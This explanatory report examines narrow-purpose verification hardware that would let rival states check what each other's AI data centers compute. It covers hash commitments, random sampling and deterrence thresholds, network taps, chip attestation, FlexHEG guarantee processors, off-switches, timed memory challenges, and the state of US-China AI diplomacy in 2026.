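# Limited-Purpose Verification Hardware for AI Data Centers: How It Would Work and Whether Rival States Could Trust It

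## Verifying what a rival state's AI chips are doing

Narrow-purpose verification hardware would let one state check what another state's AI data centers compute without gaining access to the models, data or military work inside them. Each device performs one fixed monitoring task and can report only information that both states have agreed on in advance. The main designs date from 2025 and 2026, and they respond to an old problem in arms control: a state is unlikely to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether its rival keeps to the same limit.

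Suppose two rival states agree to declare every large training run, meaning any that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to produce an AI model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives that as the approximate scale of the most powerful models in 2024. One state has a data center with 100,000 AI accelerators, circuit boards that each carry an AI chip and its memory. It declares a training run on 40,000 of them and states that the other 60,000 only answer users' requests. This state is the Prover, which wants to show that it keeps the rules, and its rival is the Verifier, which wants proof. Under a mutual agreement, each state must play both roles.

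The Prover could use a tenth of its machines to train an undeclared model in about a month, while still describing them as a chatbot service. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for hardware of that period, needs 2.5 × 10^10 seconds to perform 10^25 operations. With 10,000 accelerators, a tenth of the Prover's total, the work takes 29 days.

An honest Prover also has a hard task, because it must show that its accelerators run nothing other than what it has declared. It cannot simply give inspectors full access, since the same machines may hold a company's most valuable models or an intelligence agency's work. States believe the openness that would prove compliance would also make them less secure, a problem that Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

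### What a state can learn from outside

A large data center is hard to hide. Of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues describe, five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Commercial satellites can photograph objects smaller than a meter, so analysts can look for cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared images can show heat from the chips. If the Verifier can measure how much electricity reaches a site, or steal the figures from the grid operator, it can estimate roughly how much computing the site does. Customs records, bank transfers and whistleblowers can provide further evidence.

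A determined Prover could try to hide a data center by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, placing it inside a power plant, or dividing its work among many smaller sites. Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can cover one another's gaps, which seems right for finding big buildings full of chips.

But finding the building does not show the Verifier what its chips are doing. In the example above, the satellite image would look the same whether or not 10,000 of the accelerators were being used for an undeclared model. Total electricity use would also be much the same, because accelerators that answer users' requests all day draw a lot of power too. More detailed power readings might help somewhat. Accelerators that train a model together work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, which could hint at training. But an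 operator can smooth out these swings with batteries or filler computation, and even a clear hint would not show which model was being trained or whether the Prover had declared it.

Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities by its own means, such as how much the rival invests in chips and power plants, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute. Walking through the data center would not reveal this either, because a server that trains a model looks like one that runs a chatbot. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

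### Inside an AI data center

A server is a box that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors that load data and start programs. Servers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets with shared power and cooling. In some of the densest recent designs, one rack holds 72 accelerators. A pod is a group of accelerators, often a few hundred, that works as one unit behind a shared network link. A large data center contains many pods.

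Two networks connect all this. The frontend network carries requests, files and answers in and out. The much faster backend network carries intermediate results between accelerators. In a typical eight-accelerator server, each accelerator has its own backend link, which can be about as fast as the frontend link that the whole server shares. The backend has to be faster because a large model does not fit on one accelerator. Engineers split the model and its data across many accelerators, which have to keep passing intermediate results to one another.

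A workload is any program that runs on such a cluster. For an agreement on AI, the most important distinction is between training and inference. In training, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its output. They then compute a small change to each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) that would reduce the error. They pool these changes over the backend network, adjust the weights, and repeat the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. Inference is the use of a finished model. A request arrives over the frontend network, and the model generates an answer piece by piece while its weights stay fixed.

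Today's leading accelerators can both train models and run inference, so the Verifier has trouble telling which one a rival's chips are doing. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Until something like that happens, inference is the most natural disguise for a forbidden training run, as members of the same research group point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. To go well beyond the current frontier, they write, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something like lucrative inference. They concede that a small model trained on a single computer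 may be impossible to detect.

### Committing to records and checking a sample

The Prover could keep a record of everything its pods do and let the Verifier check some of it later. Hash commitments would let the Verifier detect whether the Prover had rewritten the records before the check. There would be far too many records to check them all, so the Verifier would check a random sample.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With the widely used SHA-256, the string has 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the file except by guessing.

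Suppose the Prover's record for one hour reads "pod 12, 09:00 to 10:00, inference, model A". On Monday the Prover attaches a long random number to the record, hashes the two together, and sends the Verifier the resulting 64 characters. The Verifier cannot tell from these characters what pod 12 was doing. Without the random number, it could hash every plausible record until one matched, because the number of plausible records is limited. On Friday the Verifier asks to check that hour. The Prover produces the record and the random number, and whoever carries out the check hashes them again. If the result matches Monday's string, the record has not changed since Monday. If the Prover had changed "training" to "inference" on Wednesday, the strings would differ.

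The Prover can commit to a million records with a single string by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove later that any one record was among the million, the Prover supplies that record and only about twenty other hashes.

A commitment does not guarantee that a record is true. If a Prover records a training run as "inference" and commits to that record, the hashes will still match when the Verifier checks them later. So the Verifier also needs some assurance that the record reflects what passed through the machines, for instance because a device on the network cable made the record from the actual traffic. It also needs a way to test whether that traffic fits the workload the Prover declared.

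As for the volume, the Verifier picks records at random. Let p be the fraction of records that are false. A single random check then has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record and finding nothing. If the Verifier makes n independent checks, the probability that every one of them finds nothing is (1 − p)^n. Provided that each check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

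1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks work about as well for a giant data center as for a small one.

Large violations are the easiest to catch. The hidden run in the example occupied a tenth of the accelerators for a month, so it would falsify roughly a tenth of that month's records, and the Verifier would probably find one with far fewer than 300 checks. A violation that touches one record in a million would take far more checks to catch, because the number needed grows about as fast as p, the share of records falsified, shrinks. How small a dangerous violation can be depends in part on where AI research goes. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumptions that better algorithms may draw much more capability from the same hardware and that developers will be able to train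 large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Either development would let a cheater use less hardware in any one place.

The formula also assumes that the Prover commits to all its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will pick, and that those records are complete. A run that left no record cannot turn up in any sample. The formula also assumes that checks are perfect, but real ones will miss some false records. If a check recognizes a false record only half the time, the Verifier has to replace p with p/2 in the formula, and needs about twice as many checks for the same confidence.

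### Where the proposal comes from

Much of nuclear arms control works by having states declare what they have and letting rivals check the declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines which parts of that history would apply to AI. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it on site. Under several treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side reported the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other verified the reports with satellites and inspections.

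Baker found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, although cheaters had tested these systems only a few times at most. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Monitoring AI chips would leave the same gap, because a device inside a declared data center cannot detect a secret one elsewhere. States would still need their satellites and customs records.

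Baker was optimistic on the whole, arguing that if states prepared properly, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed before. The preparations would be considerable. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing private data, and states would have to set up an initial, incomplete system that they could expand quickly once there was political will. Baker also conceded that verification would probably have to be less costly for AI than for nuclear weapons for states to accept it, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time.

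Baker had in mind mechanisms built into the AI chips themselves. The proposal for narrow-purpose hardware came in July 2025, in the report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their scheme has two parts. States would construct narrow-purpose verification hardware and install it in data centers, and they would create a mutually verified data center, a facility that both sides have checked and that can examine sensitive records without revealing them. (Nuclear engineers had worked on a similar principle with the information barrier, which measures a secret object and shows an inspector only an agreed result.)

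Harack and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case. They assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover even that. On these assumptions, they judged that states could not verify rules on data center computations if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. The five-year figure is only a forecast, because someone would first have to design, build and install the equipment.

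### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed on much less. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts match closely, except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By mid-November the channel was not yet operating, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters.

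War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to avoid misunderstandings. They are not arms control, because they include no means of verification or enforcement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military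 systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) also notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Data center hardware would be of little use for this promise, because a record of what a cluster computed does not establish whether a commander made the final decision.

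The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But as of early December 2026, no published agreement in force calls for narrow-purpose verification hardware. Congress is negotiating over a proposal to track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely, one of several that Anthropic's chief executive backs in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. That would be an American export rule about where chips go, and it would not cover what they compute.

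Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

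## Design requirements for hardware that reports only limited information

No agreement yet calls for this hardware, so its designers have to guess which rules it will check. The guess matters because some rules require the Verifier to know far more about a data center than others do. Four possible rules, in rising order of the detail they require, are a cap on the computation used to train any one model, a ban on undeclared training, a rule that data centers may run only approved models, and a ban on certain uses of those models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the last two as examples of what the United States and China might agree on.

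### From rules to evidence

Suppose both states forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. The Verifier then needs a training total for each model, because a site's total may not show whether any one model exceeded the cap. The 40,000 training accelerators in the earlier example perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which is enough for four models at the cap or one model at four times the cap. Each model's total must also include all the computation that went into the weights it started from. Otherwise, the Prover could stop a run just below the cap, save the weights, and load them into a supposedly new run. A site total is enough only if the site is too small to reach the cap and does not share a training run with other sites.

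Verifying a ban on undeclared training requires continuous evidence about every accelerator that is supposedly doing something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes one way to get it, called compute accounting. The Verifier would confirm how much computation the declared work takes, for instance by having secured computers repeat part of it. Power meters and other sensors would provide an estimate of the whole site's computation, and a gap between the two figures would suggest hidden work. Hidden work smaller than the estimate's margin of error could go undetected. If the estimate can be off by 5%, the Prover in the example could hide 5,000 accelerators, enough to train a 10^25-operation model in about 58 days.

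Another approach is to classify what each group of accelerators is doing. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model uses measurements such as power use, memory use and temperature to classify the machines as training or running inference. Researchers do not yet know whether this method would withstand deliberate deception. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model generates many answers and a program scores them before the weights change. Accelerators that only generate those answers are running inference, although their output is used for training.

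If data centers may run only approved models, knowing that a pod is running inference is not enough. A state could train an approved model slightly further to make it better at cyberattacks, then run the altered version. Both versions would be the same size and use the same power and number of operations per answer. The Verifier therefore needs evidence that depends on the exact weights. One way is for the Prover to commit to the approved weights in advance and keep a record of requests and answers. Recorded requests can later be rerun on the committed weights to check whether they produce the same answers. Cankaya would also have states approve the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

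Even a model's exact weights are not enough to verify a ban on certain uses, because a violation depends on what people ask for and what they get. Cankaya's examples include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unauthorized users with weapons of mass destruction. The Verifier needs the text of requests and answers to be available for a person or a machine to judge. That judgment can be difficult, since a question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine laboratory. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A system that detects it by re-running recorded computations to explain the network traffic should also detect unapproved models and hidden training.

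### How much detail the hardware should capture

Cankaya concludes that neither the total amount of computation nor its split between training and inference provides enough information. Instead, the hardware should capture evidence that identifies every forward pass, which is a single trip of data through a model's layers. A language model typically makes about one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. The evidence should also be collision-resistant, meaning that two different computations should not produce the same evidence. A power reading does not meet this requirement because many different workloads draw the same power.

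The four rules support this conclusion only in part. Cankaya is right about approved models and forbidden uses, because an honest Prover and a cheating one would produce the same totals and labels. To check a cap on training, however, the Verifier could use a record of each training run and the weights it started from, and repeat a few training steps to confirm that the run was real. Coarse evidence could also expose a large undeclared run. The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday propose might prevent one, though they would run an unapproved model just as well as an approved one.

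Baker and colleagues agree with Cankaya that verifying any rule involves much of the same work, because the Verifier always has to establish which models, data and code the Prover used before it can test them. But Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A fraud campaign might need only a few servers for a few days, so a system designed for the larger scale could catch forbidden training and still miss many forbidden uses.

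Cankaya asks readers whether identifying every forward pass is too ambitious. It probably is for two states that only want to slow down training. The best argument for it is that rules change, and states cannot later recover details they never recorded. But a fuller record also contains more of the Prover's secrets.

### What each state has to assume about the other

The working paper assumes a worst case in which the Prover and the Verifier are both states with some of the best cyberattack capabilities in the world, and each colludes with all its domestic companies. The Prover wants to break the rules in secret, and the Verifier wants to steal model weights, code and training data. The Verifier therefore cannot trust what the Prover's chipmakers or cloud companies say, and the Prover has to treat every device the Verifier installs as a possible spying tool.

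The hardware therefore has to satisfy two parties with opposite fears. The Verifier needs any cheating to be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, and the Prover needs the data center to remain at least as secure as before.

Either side could build a private copy of the equipment and practice attacks on it, which makes the equipment harder to design. Still, switching off a monitor would not help the Prover much, because the Verifier would notice that the expected hashes had stopped arriving. The Prover would have to make the monitor send false hashes and then produce data to match them in a later check.

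### Deterring a state that wants to cheat in secret

Designers cannot expect to prevent every hidden computation by opponents this capable. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties that want to compute something together while keeping their data private from one another. Methods that protected against any misbehavior were usually too slow to use, while methods that relied on everyone following the instructions gave weak protection. As a middle ground, they defined the covert adversary, a party that will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many business and diplomatic relationships.

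Their methods guarantee that honest parties catch an attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor (ε), which can be well below 100%. Cankaya applies the idea to treaties and says that fear of discovery deters a state when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose that a hidden training run is worth 10 units to the Prover, and that discovery would lose it 50 units through sanctions, lost trust and a rival who no longer feels bound by the limits. To deter the run, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/50, or 20%. If the Prover falsifies one record in a thousand, the Verifier needs at least 224 perfect random checks to exceed that threshold. With 100 checks, it has a 9.5% chance of finding a false record, and the Prover's expected loss is only 4.8 units. With 300 checks, the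 chance rises to 26% and the expected loss to 13 units, which is more than the run is worth. If the Prover faces the same 20% risk every month, its chance of staying hidden for a whole year is only about 7%.

Much depends on whether a cheater can keep its gain after discovery. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give a more general condition for honesty to be the better choice:

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

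Here U_c is the cheater's payoff if it succeeds, U_f its payoff if it fails, and U_h its payoff from honest behavior. In the example, U_c is 10 and U_h is 0. If the Prover finishes the run and keeps the model, U_f is 10 − 50 = −40, and the threshold is still 20%. If the Verifier discovers the run early enough to have it stopped, U_f is −50 and the threshold falls to about 17%.

The gap between the required chances of detection widens as the model's value grows. For a model worth 100 units, early discovery deters the Prover if the chance of detection is above 67%. If the Prover can keep the model, the chance would have to exceed 200%, so no amount of checking would deter it.

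Deterrence also fails if the Prover would lose too little from being caught. A state that plans to leave the agreement next month might put that loss at only 5 units. If it gains 10 from cheating and can keep the model, it comes out ahead even when detection is certain. The expected loss also shrinks if the Prover expects to pass off a mismatch as an equipment fault, or if the Verifier cannot convince anyone else that cheating occurred. Asharov and Orlandi note that in the basic covert model, the honest party learns of the cheating but cannot prove it to others. They add a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge against an honest party. Signed hash commitments would supply part of such a proof in a treaty.

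Random checks deter small violations least. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 accelerators answer about 17 billion requests a day. If the Verifier checks 11,000 of these at random, and a forbidden campaign makes a million requests that day, the Verifier has a 48% chance of finding at least one of them. If the campaign makes only 10,000 requests, which could be plenty for someone who wants help designing a weapon, the chance is about 0.6%.

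The Prover also cannot rely on deterrence to protect itself, because discovering that the Verifier has copied a model's weights does not undo the theft. Cankaya therefore allows some hidden communication by the Prover, as long as it is too slow to be useful, but practically no leakage to the Verifier.

### Practical requirements

Cankaya's full system exists only on paper, but the working paper sets practical requirements that would be sensible for any competing design.

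The equipment should work with existing AI hardware, because new AI chips take years to arrive. The goal is for states to be able to deploy it within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers can already produce in quantity. An important part of Cankaya's design is an active warden, a device that rewrites network traffic so that it cannot carry hidden messages. Researchers have built one from a programmable network switch, but nobody has yet built the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need.

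The monitoring hardware should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya thinks much higher spending would be reasonable to prevent a catastrophe, but expects governments and companies to accept a cheap system more easily. If the 100,000 accelerators in the example cost $4 billion, including their servers and networks, then 1% is $400 per accelerator. That is too little to buy much of a monitor for each chip, but it would provide about $100,000 for one that covers a pod of 256 accelerators.

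Software should do nearly all the checking. Cankaya expects the software to screen millions of workloads a day, even if the Verifier samples only a small fraction of the total. Human inspectors could not keep up with that volume, and they would see confidential data.

States should also be able to check new rules without replacing the hardware. Cankaya would therefore capture a model's input and output tokens, because they carry more meaning than other kinds of evidence. For example, a later rule might require models to reason in text that people can follow, and states would need that text to check compliance. Tokens alone may not distinguish two slightly different models that give the same answer, so the Prover could add hashes of some of the intermediate numbers the model calculates.

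No single supplier should be able to compromise the system. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors can defend their products against a foreign government, let alone their own. Several simple devices from different supply chains should therefore calculate the same hashes and compare results. Cankaya also assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment, because seals and other protections against tampering may not stop a capable state.

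Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions that tighten these requirements. Training across scattered sites would require monitors at small data centers too, so the equipment has to be affordable at a small scale. Rapid progress in algorithms would force states to keep revising their limits. And if a treaty covers secret military work, some of the recorded traffic will contain state secrets.

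### Simple devices and changing rules

The Prover would be foolish to let the Verifier connect an ordinary computer to its network and send it new software. This would be the easiest way for the Verifier to keep up with new rules, but the computer would have access to confidential traffic, and a single update could turn it into a tool for finding model weights and sending them out.

A fixed-function device is much harder to misuse, because its circuits perform one operation and there is no software to replace. In Cankaya's design, a network tap would copy the traffic on a cable and hash it. The tap would interpret only the addressing and transport information attached to each packet, not the contents. Its only output would be hashes. The Prover has a copy of the same traffic, so it could calculate every hash itself and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else.

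Rivals might also find it easier to agree on how to make a simple device. Harack and colleagues note that monitors outside the AI chip do not necessarily need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could produce them together in an older chip factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provides some precedent for such equipment. It depended on a device that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving one Soviet facility complied with the treaty. Work on the verification equipment had begun years before the two sides signed.

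But a device with one fixed function may be useless once the rules change. A monitor that only counts training operations could help check a cap on training, but not whether a data center runs only approved models. To check that too, the states would have to design new hardware, inspect it, and install it in every data center.

Cankaya proposes separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation. Whatever the rules are, the taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a pod and send the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the traffic. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover has to feed the matching data into an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers that examines the data and releases only an agreed verdict. Only the software in this environment depends on the rules. Cankaya prefers to put the environment inside the Prover's facility.

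If the states start with a ban on undeclared training and add a list of approved models two years later, they can keep the same taps and agree on new auditing software that runs sampled requests on the approved weights. The Verifier can also have improved software examine old records, so a Prover that disguises a violation well enough to fool today's software still risks being caught later.

This flexibility requires the Prover to store its traffic, or be able to reproduce it bit for bit, for as long as the Verifier may ask for it. If a pod's frontend link carries an average of 10 gigabits a second, one day's record takes up 108 terabytes. The example data center has about 390 pods of 256 accelerators each, so its records would total about 42 petabytes a day. The real figure could be much lower or higher, since Cankaya lists the makeup of this traffic as an open question.

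The taps do not interpret the data they hash, so one hash may cover the end of one file and the beginning of the next. To pick out a particular kind of file, the Verifier needs an index from the Prover listing which hashes belong to which file. The Prover could lie in the index, but the auditing environment can compare the index with the data.

The separation also moves the risk of spying to the auditing environment, where programmable computers, including some that the Verifier controls, work on the Prover's unencrypted data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. However, the environment might fill only three server racks, which the Prover can guard much more closely than a whole data center.

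Checking records later can also weaken deterrence. The hidden training run in the example takes 29 days, so a Verifier that audits every three months might discover it only after the Prover has the finished model. Aumann and Lindell compare this kind of situation to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. To stop a run in progress, the Verifier would need to audit every few days. But a Prover with military secrets may want a much longer delay before anyone examines its records, and Harack and colleagues list the length of that delay among the choices states would have to negotiate.

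The auditing software can examine only what the taps have captured. Cankaya would normally put the taps on the frontend network, which suits inference, but most of the traffic in a training run stays on the backend. To monitor training, the states would have to either treat a whole training cluster as one monitored unit or tap the backend links, which carry so much data that the taps could probably record only random samples. The claim that one set of records can serve almost any future rule therefore holds much better for inference than for training.

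## Where the monitoring hardware can sit: chip, server or network

States could build monitoring hardware into the AI chip, fit it around an accelerator, attach it to network cables, or use it to test what a server holds in memory. Hardware inside the chip can observe the most, but the Verifier then has to trust whoever made the chip. States can usually add cable hardware to machines already in use, though it can observe only the data that passes along the cable.

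### Inside the chip

Some AI chips already have a feature close to what a Verifier wants. In attestation, a chip makes a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures, belongs to a genuine chip.
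2. When the chip starts up, it hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
3. Whoever wants proof sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip uses its secret key to sign the hashes and the random number together. Because the number is new, the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
5. The checker uses the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature, then compares the hashes with the manufacturer's list of approved values.

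Nvidia describes much the same process for its data center chips. A program on the server collects the signed hashes and sends them to a checking service that Nvidia runs. The service compares them with reference values that the company creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware. It does not show whether the chip is training a model or running a chatbot, because the same firmware can do both.

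Confidential computing builds on attestation to hide data from whoever operates the machine. A processor reserves a protected area for a program and encrypts whatever the program writes to ordinary memory. It then issues a statement identifying the software in that area. The data's owner checks the statement and, if it is correct, sends the key that unlocks the data. For AI work, the server's main processor and its accelerator both need this protection, along with an encrypted channel between them. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, explains that the main processor establishes trust in the accelerator and manages the data passing between them. A weakness in the main processor can therefore undermine the accelerator's protection too.

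States could use these features to keep an activity log. The accelerator would record traces of what it computed, attest that approved firmware had made the record, and release the log for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have smaller margins of error than any other kind of monitoring. But researchers would first have to solve several problems, including how to identify a workload when the operator has tried to disguise its code.

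Both techniques also depend on the manufacturer's keys. Anyone with the key that signs certificates can issue one for a counterfeit chip, or for a program that imitates a chip, and the fake will pass every check. Anyone with the key that signs firmware can approve a version with a hidden function. Running the check on the Verifier's own computers does not help much. For example, Intel's service can check Nvidia accelerators locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

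Suppose China wants to verify an American data center full of Nvidia chips. It would have to assume that the American government could make Nvidia certify false answers. If China were the Prover instead, it would have to worry that firmware signed by an American company might leak China's model weights.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened these guarantees further by letting someone with hands-on access to a server defeat its protections with fairly cheap equipment. The Prover owns the building, so it has that access at all times.

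Existing chips also differ in what they support. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it monitors the older Hopper chips without attestation. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

### Designs that need new chips

New chips could have circuits built for verification. Baker and colleagues call for open-source designs that many experts can examine, and for a method of scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. Hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip, make that comparison difficult.

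An embedded off-switch is a circuit inside the chip that blocks computation unless it keeps receiving signed permission. Each permission covers a limited period or amount of work and includes a random number from the chip, so the operator cannot use it twice. A designer can scatter many copies of the circuit across the chip, so that an attacker would have to disable every copy without damaging the working circuits nearby.

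An off-switch does not need to observe the workload. Whoever issues the permissions must rely on other evidence, so the switch can enforce a rule but cannot verify that anyone has kept it. If the Verifier issues the permissions, it can shut down the Prover's AI industry during a crisis, but if the Prover issues them to itself, the switch does not restrain it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make a hostile shutdown harder, but if the Prover is one of those parties, it could also veto a justified one.

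Chipmakers may resist as well. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. The objection has some merit, since a stolen permission key could affect every chip that accepts it.

Verification hardware built into new chips would take years to have much effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading accelerator designs. The paper cites an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that older chips then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin active work. If chip production grows more slowly than it has, older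 chips will stay useful for longer.

A firmware update could provide a weaker off-switch much sooner. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would make an existing accelerator stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorized it. They could withhold authorization until auditors received evidence about recent workloads. But this off-switch would again rely on the manufacturer's keys and whatever protection the chip already has against physical attack.

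### Around the accelerator: FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne's main proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which they developed in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research funder. It adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The processor monitors how the operator uses the accelerator and checks this against agreed rules, and the enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The processor can run general-purpose programs, so states could change the rules later, but it would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

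In the most secure version, which Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, the guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path, so it can check the data itself rather than rely on the accelerator's reports. One way to build this is to replace the network interface controller, the component that connects the accelerator to the network. Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might be able to do this without the chipmaker's help.

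FlexHEG could enforce a rule as well as report whether it was followed. If training runs were capped at 10^25 operations, for instance, the guarantee processors across a cluster could count a run's operations and give the Verifier only the total, or only a statement that the run stayed below the cap. They could also stop the accelerators before the run reached the cap.

Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure than reporting does. For reporting, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can open many devices without leaving signs. That deters a Prover that fears discovery, but not one that has decided to abandon the agreement openly. For enforcement, Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that, when attacked, permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can remove the controls or extract the secret keys. Such an enclosure could destroy expensive equipment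 by mistake, which is one reason they require false alarms to be rare.

States could add some versions of the monitoring hardware to existing servers. A guarantee processor could plug into a spare expansion slot and read the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia already allows other companies' devices to do. However, the data passes through several components on the way, and a skilled attacker might use one of them to feed the processor false readings. Nvidia's confidential computing, as of early 2025, also blocked this kind of access, so Nvidia might have to change that security feature to let the processor work. An added device is also easier to detach from the accelerator than one built into the chip.

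Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra 1% to 2% in cost would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulators required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the plan. At the earlier example's rough figure of $40,000 per accelerator, 5% would allow $2,000 for each accelerator's monitoring device. The example data center would need 100,000 of these devices, while monitoring by pod would require monitors for about 390 pods.

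FlexHEG is the most capable of these proposals, but it requires the most trust. Its guarantee processor handles unencrypted data, and both states have to believe that it contains no backdoor. Most of the design was also unbuilt when Petrie and Aarne wrote about it in April 2025. They mention a prototype that measured an accelerator's power use from outside, but list the enclosure, a trustworthy processor and automatic checking of rules as future projects. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030.

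### Testing what a server holds in memory

A server could hold a second model or an undeclared program in its memory. The Verifier can test for this with timed memory challenges, which do not depend on any key inside the chip. It first sends the server enough random data to fill its memory. Nobody can compress random data, so a server that keeps all of it has no room for anything else. The Verifier then names a starting address. The server reads the value there and uses it to calculate the next address, so it cannot look ahead. It repeats this for perhaps a million steps, then returns one number, which the Verifier compares with the result from its own copy of the data.

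The Prover could move some of the random data to another server and fetch it when needed, but reading it would take longer. Cankaya's working paper gives roughly 100 nanoseconds for a read from local memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for a read from another server. A million local reads would take about a tenth of a second, while a million remote reads would take one to two seconds.

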